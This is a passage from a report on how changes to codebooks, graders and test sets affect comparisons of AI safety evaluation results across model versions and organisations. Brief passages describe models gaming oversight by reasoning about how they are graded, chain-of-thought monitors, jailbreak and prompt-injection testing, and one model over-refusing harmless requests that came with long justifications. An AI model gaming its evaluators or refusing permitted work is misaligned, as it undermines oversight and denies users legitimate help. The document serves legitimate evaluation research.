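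Pinning the judge prevents unannounced changes but does not make it accurate, and providers eventually withdraw old models. A pinned judge may also misclassify newer attempts. Alloula and colleagues tested this with 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, roughly when the judges' training data ended. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe, by 0.06, or about 10%. But adding such explanations to the prompt changes the judge, so the red team needs to rerun the control set.

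## Comparing successive model versions

AI developers often publish a *system card*, a report on safety tests, when they release a model. Most cards also give results for a few older models, so readers can see whether the new one does better.

Few of these results come from human red teaming. Usually the developer assembles a set of prompts, runs the model on them, and has a grader, often an LLM judge, assess each response. The developer can later run the same prompts on an older model. Nobody can rerun a human red-team round this way, because the attackers wrote each message after reading the model's previous answer. Replayed to another model, those messages would be replies to answers it never gave.

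The figures are also failure rates rather than harm counts, because the developer decides how many prompts to write for each category. A red team that adds a code relabels attempts it already has, but a developer that adds a category writes new prompts. To measure the effect of the revision, the developer therefore has to run the same model on both versions of the test.

### How OpenAI replaced its tests

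By 2025, OpenAI's models were scoring so well on its standard tests for disallowed content that the tests were *saturated*, meaning they could no longer show much progress. OpenAI replaced them with the Production Benchmarks, made from difficult conversations in real use. It built these around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A model's score could therefore fall when OpenAI switched tests, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

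Choosing prompts that an old model failed also favours its successor. Suppose two equally safe models each fail 5% of prompts, independently of each other. On a test built from the prompts the old model failed, it would score 0% and the new one about 95%. Real models probably share more weaknesses, which would make the bias smaller. OpenAI acknowledges the problem for one of its jailbreak tests, which measure whether attackers can get round a model's restrictions. It says older models are expected to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

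In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI added two test categories, emotional reliance and mental health, and ran the new tests on both the earlier and updated versions of the model. The share of acceptable responses rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health. Testing only the updated model would not have shown this improvement. A red team that adds a code for emotional dependence can search old transcripts for it, but will find few cases if the earlier attackers never tried to elicit it.

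OpenAI later added simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which also changed the unit it scored. Its standard tests grade only the model's final response, while the simulations grade every response and report the share that comply with policy. If 100 conversations have ten responses each, and the only violations are in the final responses of 20 conversations, the standard method gives a score of 80%. The newer method gives 98%, because 980 of the 1,000 responses comply.

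With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, OpenAI also replaced its jailbreak test, based on the StrongREJECT benchmark, with multi-turn attacks derived from red-teaming exercises. It ran the new test on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and found a large improvement between the first two and a smaller one between the last two. Scores on tests like this depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In its multi-turn tests for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would score 99% against one attempt but about 37% against 100.

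The March card also included a pilot test of more ordinary use. OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 traffic, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 write a new final response to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million responses, before counting the effect of other safeguards. This is much closer than any red-team figure to an estimate of how often a harm occurs. But the earlier turns came from conversations with GPT-5.2, and OpenAI notes that both the traffic and its labelling process change over time.

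Sometimes a problem with the grader makes a model look worse. OpenAI tests whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on two groups of these tests. After reading some of the cases, OpenAI's staff concluded that much of the decline might come from a mismatch in one group, where the monitor flagged anything broadly suspicious but the grader checked for a specific kind of misconduct. In the other group, the monitor often detected that the model had used a hint in its reasoning, while the grader found no effect on the answer. OpenAI plans to leave both tests out of future system cards until it has fixed them, which will interrupt the series of results.

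OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns that scores from previous cards that do not appear in its results table are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time. The same model name may also refer to different versions, since the card's comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and may differ from those published at launch.

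The main measure had also changed. In March, OpenAI called it "not_unsafe" and checked whether the model had produced disallowed output. In September, OpenAI called it "safe completion rate" and checked both responses and actions. The two descriptions may mean the same thing for a chatbot that only writes text, but for an agent that can delete files or send money, the newer measure could count failures that the older one would miss.

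Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI clarified two categories. *Metagaming* is when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. *Oversight gaming* is a special case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test's result. OpenAI also removed a plot comparing metrics "to reduce confusion". On 22 September, 19 days after publication, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

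Replacement tests can also saturate quickly. OpenAI dropped two older tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker tries to override a model's instructions, often by hiding new ones in material the model reads. Astra already scores 99.99% on one of the replacements, which OpenAI introduced with the previous model, GPT-5.6, so OpenAI will probably need a harder test to measure further progress.

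### The same Claude models in successive cards

Anthropic's system cards regularly report how often its models respond harmlessly to harmful single-message requests. Anthropic retests some older models for each card, so readers can follow one model across several cards. The cards below run from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Earliest score here | Later scores | Failures per 10,000 requests, earliest to latest |
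|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 99.78% (Nov 2025) | 99.69%, then 99.68% (both Feb 2026) | 22 → 32 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.31% (Nov 2025) | 98.70%, then 98.62% (both Feb 2026) | 69 → 138 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.87% (Nov 2025) | 97.95%, then 97.89% (both Feb 2026) | 113 → 211 |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% (Feb 2026) | 99.63% (Feb 2026), then 99.27% (Apr 2026) | 36 → 73 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 99.38% (Feb 2026) | 97.71% (June 2026) | 62 → 229 |
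| Mythos Preview | 97.84% (Apr 2026) | 95.86% (June 2026) | 216 → 414 |

Every model's score fell, and four of the six failure rates roughly doubled. Sonnet 4.6's failure rate more than tripled in just over four months. Anthropic attributes the differences to changes in its tests, not in the models.

Chance cannot explain the larger falls. Anthropic gives a margin of error of ±0.06 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6's February score and ±0.13 for its June score. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is the square root of 0.06² + 0.13², or about 0.14. The score fell by 1.67 points, about twelve times that margin. The differences between the two February cards are all within their margins.

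Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes some of the revisions. Anthropic added Hindi to the six existing languages and created a category for high-yield explosives. Adding Hindi barely changed Sonnet 4.5's overall score, because the model scored 97.92% in Hindi and averaged 97.95% in the other six languages. Its English score fell from 99.31% to 98.60%. The explosives prompts could explain the whole fall if Sonnet 4.5 failed about 15% of them, assuming that all 15 categories had equal weight and nothing else changed. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because Anthropic reported only the combined figure.

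In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview changed the categories again. According to *Section 8*, an independent summary of the card's appendix, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests, and merged two child-safety tests. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the substance prompts, while Opus 4.6 failed less than 5%. This new category accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two models' overall scores.

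A further revision must have followed, because Mythos Preview's score fell by another two points between April and June, when the substances category was already in place. The June figure includes only responses given with the model's "thinking" mode on, but this is unlikely to have caused the drop, since thinking raised every model's score on this test in the February cards. Anthropic cites "routine evaluation updates" without saying whether it changed the prompts, the grader or both.

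### Reading the new model's score

When Anthropic tested both models for the June card, Sonnet 5 scored 1.06 points lower than Sonnet 4.6. The gap between their launch scores is larger, at 2.73 points (96.65% for Sonnet 5 and 99.38% for Sonnet 4.6). The remaining 1.67 points of that gap come from the revised test. The same subtraction separates the effect of a revision from other changes in harm counts.

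The remaining difference of 1.06 points is too large to be chance, but it depends heavily on which categories the test includes. Anthropic says the main cause was conversations about illegal substances, in which Sonnet 5's advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses. The February test did not have that category. If the 16 categories in the June test have equal weight, a gap of 17 points on substances alone would account for the entire difference. Sonnet 5 might therefore have matched its predecessor on the February categories.

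The ranking also depends on the setup. With the instructions Anthropic gives the models in its own chat product, Sonnet 5 scored 99.20% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.29%. Each comparison is valid for its setup, but combining one figure from each would misstate the size of the change, and possibly its direction.

Changing the test can also make an unchanged level of safety look like a decline. Opus 4.6 scored 99.64% at launch, 0.14 points below Opus 4.5's score from November, which is more than the margin of error of about 0.06 points for that difference. When Anthropic ran both models on the February test, the gap shrank to 0.05 points, which chance could explain.

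When two models never appear in the same card, a reader can try to compare them through a third model that appears with each. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 did 1.49 points better than Sonnet 4.5, and four months later it found that Sonnet 5 did 1.06 points worse than Sonnet 4.6. Combining these differences suggests Sonnet 5 is 0.43 points better than Sonnet 4.5, whereas subtracting the two models' published scores suggests it is 1.24 points worse. The linked estimate is more reasonable, but it assumes that Sonnet 4.6's advantage over Sonnet 4.5 would be the same on the newer prompts. To check that assumption, Anthropic would have to run Sonnet 4.5 on the June test.

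Comparing models side by side avoids this difficulty. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic described Opus 5's results on its safeguards tests as comparable to Opus 4.8's. A reader can accept that judgement without knowing how either model would have scored on an older test.

### When the grader changes

Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which a language model plays a user who tries to steer the model under test towards harm. Staff write a description of the user's goals and tactics, and a grader applies separate rules for each kind of harm. A change to the description, the simulated user or the grading rules can alter the score.

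In the self-harm conversations, *Section 8* scores Mythos Preview at 94% and Opus 4.6 at 64%. Anthropic had updated the graders to check whether the model referred users to crisis services and how it presented the role of an AI. It applied the new rules to both models, so switching graders doesn't by itself explain the 30-point difference. But the difference may come largely from the two behaviors the new rules check, and the models might have scored much closer together under rules that ignored them.

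These tests also have more sampling error than the single-message ones. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used 93 scenarios across ten kinds of harm and ran each ten times, which gives about 93 conversations per kind. Opus 4.5 failed 4% of those about tracking and surveillance, with a margin of four points, and Opus 4.1 failed 3%, with a margin of three. Anthropic rightly treated this difference as not significant. On deadly weapons, Opus 4.5 failed 5% and Opus 4.1 failed 22%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

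The eight-point margin on the 22% figure is about what 93 independent conversations would give. But ten runs of one scenario probably resemble each other, as repeated attempts by one red teamer do, so the true margin may be wider.

### Models that miss the new test

For the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic substantially revised its test conversations on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats and tactics. It ran several older models on the new version and warned that their scores might differ from those in earlier cards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same new model, had been released earlier in June. They show only "n/a" because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US government export-control directive and did not include them in the new test.

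The card still has single-message scores for the two most capable models Anthropic had released. Its surveillance results, however, leave both out and compare Sonnet 5 only with older models, so readers cannot tell whether Sonnet 5 handles surveillance conversations better or worse than those two. Any surveillance scores in the two models' own card came from the earlier version of the test, so they cannot be used for this comparison.

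A developer that changes the grader can regrade saved responses without access to the old model, but if it changes the prompts, it needs the model to answer them. The break in comparisons may also be temporary. In September 2026, Anthropic was again comparing a new model with Mythos 5, this time on cybersecurity. Outside researchers are in a weaker position because they usually reach commercial models through the developer's service and lose access when the developer withdraws them.

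Some tests change less often. In November 2025, Anthropic measured political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair asked for the same thing from opposing political sides. Anthropic's summary for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 describes an open-source test with the same numbers of pairs and topics. Even if the prompts are identical, readers comparing the scores need to know whether the later test also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

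### Eight models on one set of prompts

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, kept the prompts fixed from the start. Twenty-six red teamers wrote 726 prompts designed to elicit help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and each of these had a counterpart that combined text with an image. The team ran all the prompts on four models, then on a later model from each of the same four developers. People who didn't know which model had written each response rated its harmfulness from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), giving 82,256 ratings in total.

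Ford and colleagues report that attacks became more successful against the newer GPT and Claude models and less successful against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. For GPT, the overall success rate rose from 0.19 to 0.27. These figures match the share of ratings above 1, so even a "mildly harmful" response seems to count towards a successful attack. The study's full distribution of ratings allows a comparison with stricter thresholds:

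| Older → newer model | At least mildly harmful | At least moderately harmful | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 37.6% → 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 20.5% → 18.2% |

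For three of the families, the direction of change is the same at every threshold. GPT-5, however, looks worse than GPT-4o if mildly harmful responses count as successes and better if they do not. The conclusion that GPT became less safe therefore depends on the definition of success, even though the prompts and the rating scale stayed the same.

A change in how the models decline requests may explain the result for GPT. Standard refusals, such as "I can't help with that", made up 62.8% of the ratings for GPT-4o but only 0.4% of those for GPT-5. Most of GPT-5's other responses were harmless, but longer answers give raters more to object to, and "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4.0% to 13.9%. Raters were still marking refusals, since the share for Qwen rose from about 31% to 40%.

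The raters did change, with seventeen people rating the older models and twelve rating the newer ones. One of the study's statistical models lists 29 participants, which suggests that nobody rated both generations. Part of any difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 could therefore come from the change in raters. Raters disagreed most often between ratings of 1 and 2, and the cutoff for the published success rate falls between those two ratings.

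Ford and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual raters. In the adjusted results, comparisons between generations are much less certain than comparisons within one. The standard error is 0.24 for GPT-5 against GPT-4o, compared with 0.06 for Pixtral 12B against GPT-4o, both of which the same people rated. The adjustment cannot remove a difference shared by the whole second group, such as different training. Stricter raters alone would not explain the pattern, since they would have raised the figures for all four families, and two fell. But they could have exaggerated the rise for Claude or hidden part of the fall for Pixtral. This would have been easier to check if the second group had also rated some of the older responses.

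Some of the published figures also conflict. The main text gives GPT-4o's success rate for text prompts as 0.043, while the appendix gives 0.30. The appendix figure is more credible, because the appendix's overall rate agrees with the distribution of ratings and its separate rates agree with the changes the team reports for GPT.

A fixed prompt set also becomes outdated. The 726 prompts cover three broad harms in US English, and each uses a single message and still images. They would not reveal a model that encourages emotional dependence over a long conversation, or an agent that takes a harmful action. A developer can also train its next model on public prompts, and the team published a sample of its data. If scores then improved, the model might have become safer in general or only better at handling those prompts.

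Running an old test alongside a new one gives both continuity and coverage. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept its nearly saturated set because it could still reveal clear regressions, and added a more difficult set. The harmless requests in the harder set came with long justifications or academic framing. Sonnet 4.5 refused the fewest harmless requests on the standard set (0.09%, compared with 0.68% for Opus 4.6) but the most on the harder set (8.50%, compared with 0.04%). Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat an elaborate explanation as a sign of deception, a weakness that the standard prompts had barely tested.

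## Comparing organisations that use different codebooks

A team that revises its own codebook usually knows which old code each new one came from. Two organisations that wrote their codebooks separately have no such history, and they may use the same name for different attempts. One organisation's "harassment" might overlap with three of the other's codes, each of which also covers attempts the first would label differently.

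Counts can also differ for reasons unrelated to definitions. One organisation may count conversations while another counts single prompts or, as Gray Swan does in its latest contest, every user message. One may allow several codes per attempt and another only one. Outsiders can rarely resolve these differences by recoding the attempts, because organisations often keep transcripts private, sometimes with good reason. In 2024 the consortium MLCommons released the prompts from a trial version of its safety benchmark but not the models' responses. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* that some responses could enable harm, for example by naming hackers' websites.

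### The same ten attempts under two codebooks

In the following invented example, two organisations code the same ten attempts. Organisation A gives each attempt one code, while Organisation B allows two.

| Attempt | What the red teamer asked for | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cruel joke about people from a region | hate | abuse |
| 2 | Insults about a colleague's accent | hate | abuse |
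| 3 | A false news story blaming a religious group for a fire | hate | abuse, deception |
| 4 | Invented crime figures for an ethnic group | hate | deception |
| 5 | A forged bank letter | fraud | deception |
| 6 | A scam email that seems to come from a bank | fraud | deception |
| 7 | A threatening message to a neighbour | harassment | abuse |
| 8 | A fake dating profile of a former partner | harassment | deception |
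| 9 | A starvation diet | health | dangerous advice |
| 10 | A fake medical study promoting a dangerous cure | health | dangerous advice, deception |

Organisation A reports hate as the leading harm, with four of the ten attempts, while Organisation B reports deception, with six. Neither has made a mistake; the results differ because A's codebook has no code for deception and B's has none for hate.

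A reader who saw only the totals could not convert one set into the other, because the codes overlap. B's "deception" includes attempts from all four of A's codes, and A's "hate" attempts are split between B's "abuse" and "deception", with one attempt counted under both.

Deception also leads because B allows more than one code per attempt. If B allowed only one, and its coders chose "abuse" for attempt 3 and "dangerous advice" for attempt 10, deception would fall to four attempts and tie with abuse. The unit of counting also affects the results. Suppose the red teamer needed eight messages to get the scam email and one for each of the other attempts. If A counted messages, fraud would lead with 9 of 17, or 53%, and hate would have only 24%.

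### Two taxonomies with no matching categories

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give an example of how two harm taxonomies can differ. They trained a small safety classifier to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. To check that it could apply unfamiliar rules, they tested it on a second taxonomy that they had designed separately. The training taxonomy has 73 narrow categories, derived from 11 existing taxonomies, and the test taxonomy has 52. No narrow category in one corresponds exactly to a category in the other.

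| Subject | Training taxonomy | Test taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 15 categories | 4 categories |
| Crime | 13 categories under one heading | 12 categories under three headings |
| Privacy | 2 categories | 4 categories, including identity theft |
| Health | 4 categories, including requests for suicide support | 4 categories, including child abuse |
| Getting round a model's safeguards | 3 categories | none |

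The table shows why comparing broad headings may not help. Most headings correspond loosely, but the test taxonomy puts child abuse under health, so two organisations using these lists could report different health totals for the same attempts. The team made the taxonomies different on purpose, so the table doesn't show how far two ordinary organisations would diverge.

Organisations could get comparable counts by each running the same classifier, one that can apply any written category, on their own transcripts with the same set of questions. With public training data alone, the model had an F1 score of 61.1% on categories from the test taxonomy. Adding generated examples that contrasted neighbouring categories raised this to 84.4%, and the finished model scored 91.3% on the final test. But language models had written the test texts to fit one category and not its neighbour. The classifier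 would probably do worse on real attempts, which often don't fit so clearly into one category, like the false story about a religious group.

### Sorting three collections with one taxonomy

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) sorts three unrelated collections into common categories. The collections describe risks and incidents, not red-team attempts, but the difficulties are similar. The first came from model cards on the Hugging Face website, which are the documentation that developers publish with their models. The second was the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks. The third was the AI Incident Database, with 869 incidents drawn from media reports.

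The team had the language model GPT-4o sort the model-card risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. It classified each item three times, and the team kept only categories that it chose at least twice. Four of the categories show how much the collections differed:

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' repository | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
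| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both pay too little attention to malicious use and misinformation. For malicious use, the gap between developers and incidents is large enough that considerable coding error would not eliminate it. The gap between researchers and incidents is less certain, because the team used the repository's existing human labels instead of labels from GPT-4o.

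They checked GPT-4o's labels against human labels, and 83% matched. GPT-4o put 32 risks under malicious use that people had put elsewhere. If the check covered all 967 risks, those 32 would add about 3 percentage points to the researchers' 17%, unless mismatches in the other direction offset them. Classifying everything three times would not reveal this kind of difference, since a model can assign the same label every time.

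Rao and colleagues argue that many of the mismatches were not errors, because the categories overlap. One risk in the repository concerned AI-generated content that could spread false information, bias and private data. GPT-4o classified it as misinformation, while the human coders had classified it as discrimination and toxicity.

A common taxonomy lets readers compare collections, but the percentages still depend on which taxonomy the researchers choose. Under the repository's categories, discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks in the model-card catalog. When the team sorted the same catalog with an older taxonomy from DeepMind, the nearest category, representation and toxicity, made up more than 62%. DeepMind's taxonomy has no category for technical failures and limitations, so risks that fitted nowhere else ended up under representation and toxicity.

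The team also had to choose what to count. About 96% of the risk sections in the model cards were exact copies of others. The catalog lists 2,863 distinct risks, but the team counted all 37,401 mentions, including repeats, when comparing it with the other two collections, reasoning that those also contain repeats. A red team must likewise decide whether to count repeats when one worker submits dozens of attempts from a template.

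### Inherited categories

Some organisations have unintentionally related codebooks because they started from the same public dataset. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who work with red-teaming datasets. Ten of them reused existing datasets, and these practitioners often adopted the dataset's definitions of harm as well. One built on BeaverTails, a collection of questions in 14 harm categories. Other practitioners inherited their definitions from software. One used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts, then kept those whose responses another classifier marked as harmful.

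Organisations that start from the same dataset are easier to compare if they leave it unchanged. If they edit it or use only a sample, they could report using the same dataset but have tested different mixtures of harms. One practitioner removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench dataset because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright violation. Another sampled mostly requests for illegal suggestions, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities.

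Agreement between two organisations is also weaker evidence if they inherited data from the same source. Both may find that privacy attacks are rare because they drew on the same dataset, which contained few of them. The number of prompts in a category can also overstate how well it is covered. The practitioner who used BeaverTails found that many of its harmful actions were rewordings of one another, so a category with many prompts could contain only a few distinct requests.

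Practitioners who collected conversations themselves had more freedom to choose their categories. One defined 22 categories in advance, while another grouped the conversations into six afterwards. Most of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence of how often companies inherit their categories.

### The case for a shared standard

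Organisations that use different categories have to map one list onto another to compare their results. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that developers who published safety results generally chose narrow and idiosyncratic sets of tests. They cited a review which found that, of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

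A shared list of category names achieves little without shared definitions and rules for difficult cases. MLCommons provides both for its AILuminate benchmark, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Under its rules, a chatbot may write a scene in which one bank robber encourages another, but may not encourage a user to rob a bank. If a response is truly ambiguous, annotators should assume benign intent. Without such rules, two organisations that both have a category called "non-violent crimes" could easily decide these cases differently.

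Using the same grader for every model removes another source of difference. AILuminate does this with one group of automated evaluators. They are tuned to miss few unsafe responses, so they flag too many safe ones. But MLCommons grades each model against a reference system scored by the same evaluators, which offsets much of this bias.

Gray Swan goes further and has its own researchers write the tests and run new models on them. In November 2026 it reported a 5.7% chance that a single attack would get help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can compare these figures directly because the same organisation measured both. But they have to trust its choice of attacks, because it keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

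### The case against

A standard can draw attention away from harms it does not list. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate ignores bias and does not represent expert attackers. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the benchmark covers only single exchanges, whereas hazards such as bias need a longer context or repeated interactions. Its categories also omit encouraging emotional dependence. A red team that replaced its own codebook with this one would lose its code for attempts to elicit that behaviour, and a later reader might conclude from the missing count that the problem did not exist.

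Rules that keep categories separate can leave gaps between them. MLCommons wrote each prompt in the 2024 trial version of its benchmark to fit exactly one category, which prevented double counting. But many requests about weapons of mass destruction also concern terrorism. Vidgen and colleagues say the benchmark included only weapons prompts unrelated to terrorism, although people attacking a model have no reason to keep the two subjects separate.

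There may also be several standards. HELM Safety has separate categories for fraud and deception, while AILuminate puts fraud under non-violent crimes and has no category for deception, even though some researchers worked on both. China is building a state-led benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and false statements by models, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a scale for jailbreak severity, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

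These objections are good reasons to use a standard alongside a local codebook rather than avoid standards. A red team could give each attempt a detailed local code and a standard code, then publish both counts. It would still have to deal with revisions, because standards change too.

### How MLCommons revised its categories

MLCommons' trial version, v0.5, had 13 hazard categories but tested only seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. AILuminate v1.0 has 12 categories and tests them all. The number fell because MLCommons merged elections into specialised advice, which also covers financial, medical and legal matters. It did not split any category. The other 11 kept their names, but some of their definitions changed:

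| Category | v0.5 | v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Excludes fad diets and other disordered eating that does not cause serious harm | Lists disordered eating without that exclusion |
| Violent crimes | Examples concern violence against people | Also covers cruelty to animals |
| Hate | Has a subcategory for physical harm, including genocide | Covers demeaning or dehumanising people; genocide and hate-motivated violence come under violent crimes |
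| Sex-related crimes | Examples include prostitution and indecent exposure | Omits those examples and adds bestiality |

The only change in category names from v0.5 to v1.0 is that v1.0 drops elections, but what the categories cover may also have changed. For example, a response encouraging a fad diet, which v0.5 left out of self-harm, might count under v1.0.

The makeup of the overall score changed more than the definitions suggest. The official v1.0 test has 1,000 prompts for each category, so 5,000 of its 12,000 prompts (42%) come from the five categories that v0.5 did not test. MLCommons made the v0.5 prompts by inserting phrases into templates, while three outside suppliers wrote the v1.0 prompts. A change in a model's overall failure rate could come from any of these revisions.

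MLCommons warned against using v0.5 to judge how safe a system is. Its rules require anyone publishing results from a withdrawn version to state that they are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision making". Scientific papers may include new results from a withdrawn version if they also report results from the newest one, which would let researchers run the same model on both and measure the effect of the revision. Outsiders can't do this with the published v0.5 results because MLCommons did not name the models.

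The number of categories has stayed at 12 since then. Version 1.1, released in February 2025, added French (MLCommons, 2025). The benchmark's page on the MLCommons website describes the safety test as v1.0, also with 12 categories. The same page lists a draft companion test for jailbreaks, which uses the same taxonomy and is also numbered v0.5, so "v0.5" could refer to either test. More changes are likely, since MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes work on tests for agents and for models that handle images as well as text.

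Even with fixed categories, AILuminate grades from different years may not be comparable. A model is rated "Good" if its failure rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the reference system, and "Fair" if it is at least 1.5 but less than 3 times as high. MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time. If the reference's failure rate fell from 2% to 1%, a model whose rate stayed at 2% would drop from "Good" to "Fair".

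AILuminate's grades for each hazard also group failures by the hazard in the prompt, not the harm in the response. If a prompt about defamation leads a model to give advice on committing fraud, AILuminate counts a failure under defamation. A red team that coded the response would count it under fraud. Two organisations that used the AILuminate categories could therefore still report different counts if one coded prompts and the other coded responses.

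### Exchanging a few attempts

Two organisations can learn how their codebooks relate without pooling all their data. Each picks perhaps 100 attempts that it is willing to share, then removes personal details and its own codes. Each organisation then codes all 200 attempts with its own codebook, and they compare the results attempt by attempt. They should agree beforehand on the unit to be coded, and record every code that applies even if they normally allow only one.

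Suppose Organisations A and B code the same attempts, and A labels 30 of them "harassment". If B gives 27 of those 30 its code "personal abuse" and uses that code for only two other attempts, the two codes are close enough for a rough comparison. If B divides A's 40 "hate" attempts almost equally between "abuse" and "deception", no single count from B is comparable to A's "hate" count.

The organisations also need to know whether their definitions or their coders caused the differences. Each team can test this by recoding some of the attempts with the other's codebook. If A's coders then choose the same codes as B's, the definitions explain most of the disagreement. If they don't, the two teams are probably reading the same wording differently, and a table matching the codes would hide that difference.

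A small exchange gives only approximate answers. If B's code matches A's in 18 of 20 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The organisations should therefore include extra attempts from rare categories and from the borders between codes. Such a set would not represent either collection, so converting one organisation's totals into the other's requires a separate sample drawn for that purpose.

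Some material is too dangerous or illegal to share. For certain categories, the organisations could exchange the attackers' messages without the model's responses. Coders can often tell from the messages what an attacker wanted, but not whether the attack succeeded. The organisations could also start with the roughly 1,200 AILuminate practice prompts, a tenth of the total, that MLCommons has released under an open licence. Each prompt has only one assigned category, so they would need to add mixed cases, like the false news story in the ten-attempt example.

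## Recoding old attempts and coding a bridge sample

A team that revises its own codebook is better placed than two organisations exchanging a few attempts, because it usually still has every transcript. It can choose among four remedies, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Remedy | What the team does | What readers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Recode everything | Applies the new version to every old attempt | Every category, including new ones |
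| Code a bridge sample | Applies both versions to some attempts and estimates the rest | Every category, but with wide margins for rare ones |
| Add up to the old parent | Adds the parts of a split code back together | Only codes that split cleanly |
| Report the break | Publishes two separate series | Only rounds coded under the same version |

### Recoding every attempt

Fully recoding the old attempts gives the old round's count under the new version of the codebook, which is usually the missing number when calculating a revision effect. The team should freeze the new version first, then shuffle the old and new attempts together and hide each attempt's round and old code from the coders. Any shift in the coders' standards during the work will then affect both rounds about equally.

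New coders may read attempts differently from the original coders. To separate this difference from the effect of the new definitions, the current coders can also apply version 1 to some of the old attempts and compare their labels with the original ones.

Some revisions need less rereading. In the 400-attempt example, the attempts that changed category came from "self-harm" and "other", and the team also had to divide "fraud". Those three codes held 200 attempts. The other 200, under "hate" and "violence", kept their codes, but the team would have had to read some of them to know that. If it read 50 at random and none needed a new code, probably no more than about ten of the 200 would need one.

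Recoding is impossible if the team has deleted the transcripts, and it may cost too much if there are millions of them. Most alternatives involve reading fewer attempts and estimating the rest.

### How US statisticians bridged two lists of diseases

A *bridge sample* is a set of attempts coded under both the old and the new version of the codebook. Health statisticians have long used the same method with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's list of diseases and causes of death. The United States used the ninth revision for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and switched to the tenth in 1999. The tenth has about 8,000 categories instead of about 5,000, and it changed some of the rules for choosing a single underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions.

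Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) measured the effect in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* by taking deaths from 1996, which already had ninth-revision codes, and coding them again under the tenth revision. Their sample contained 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%.

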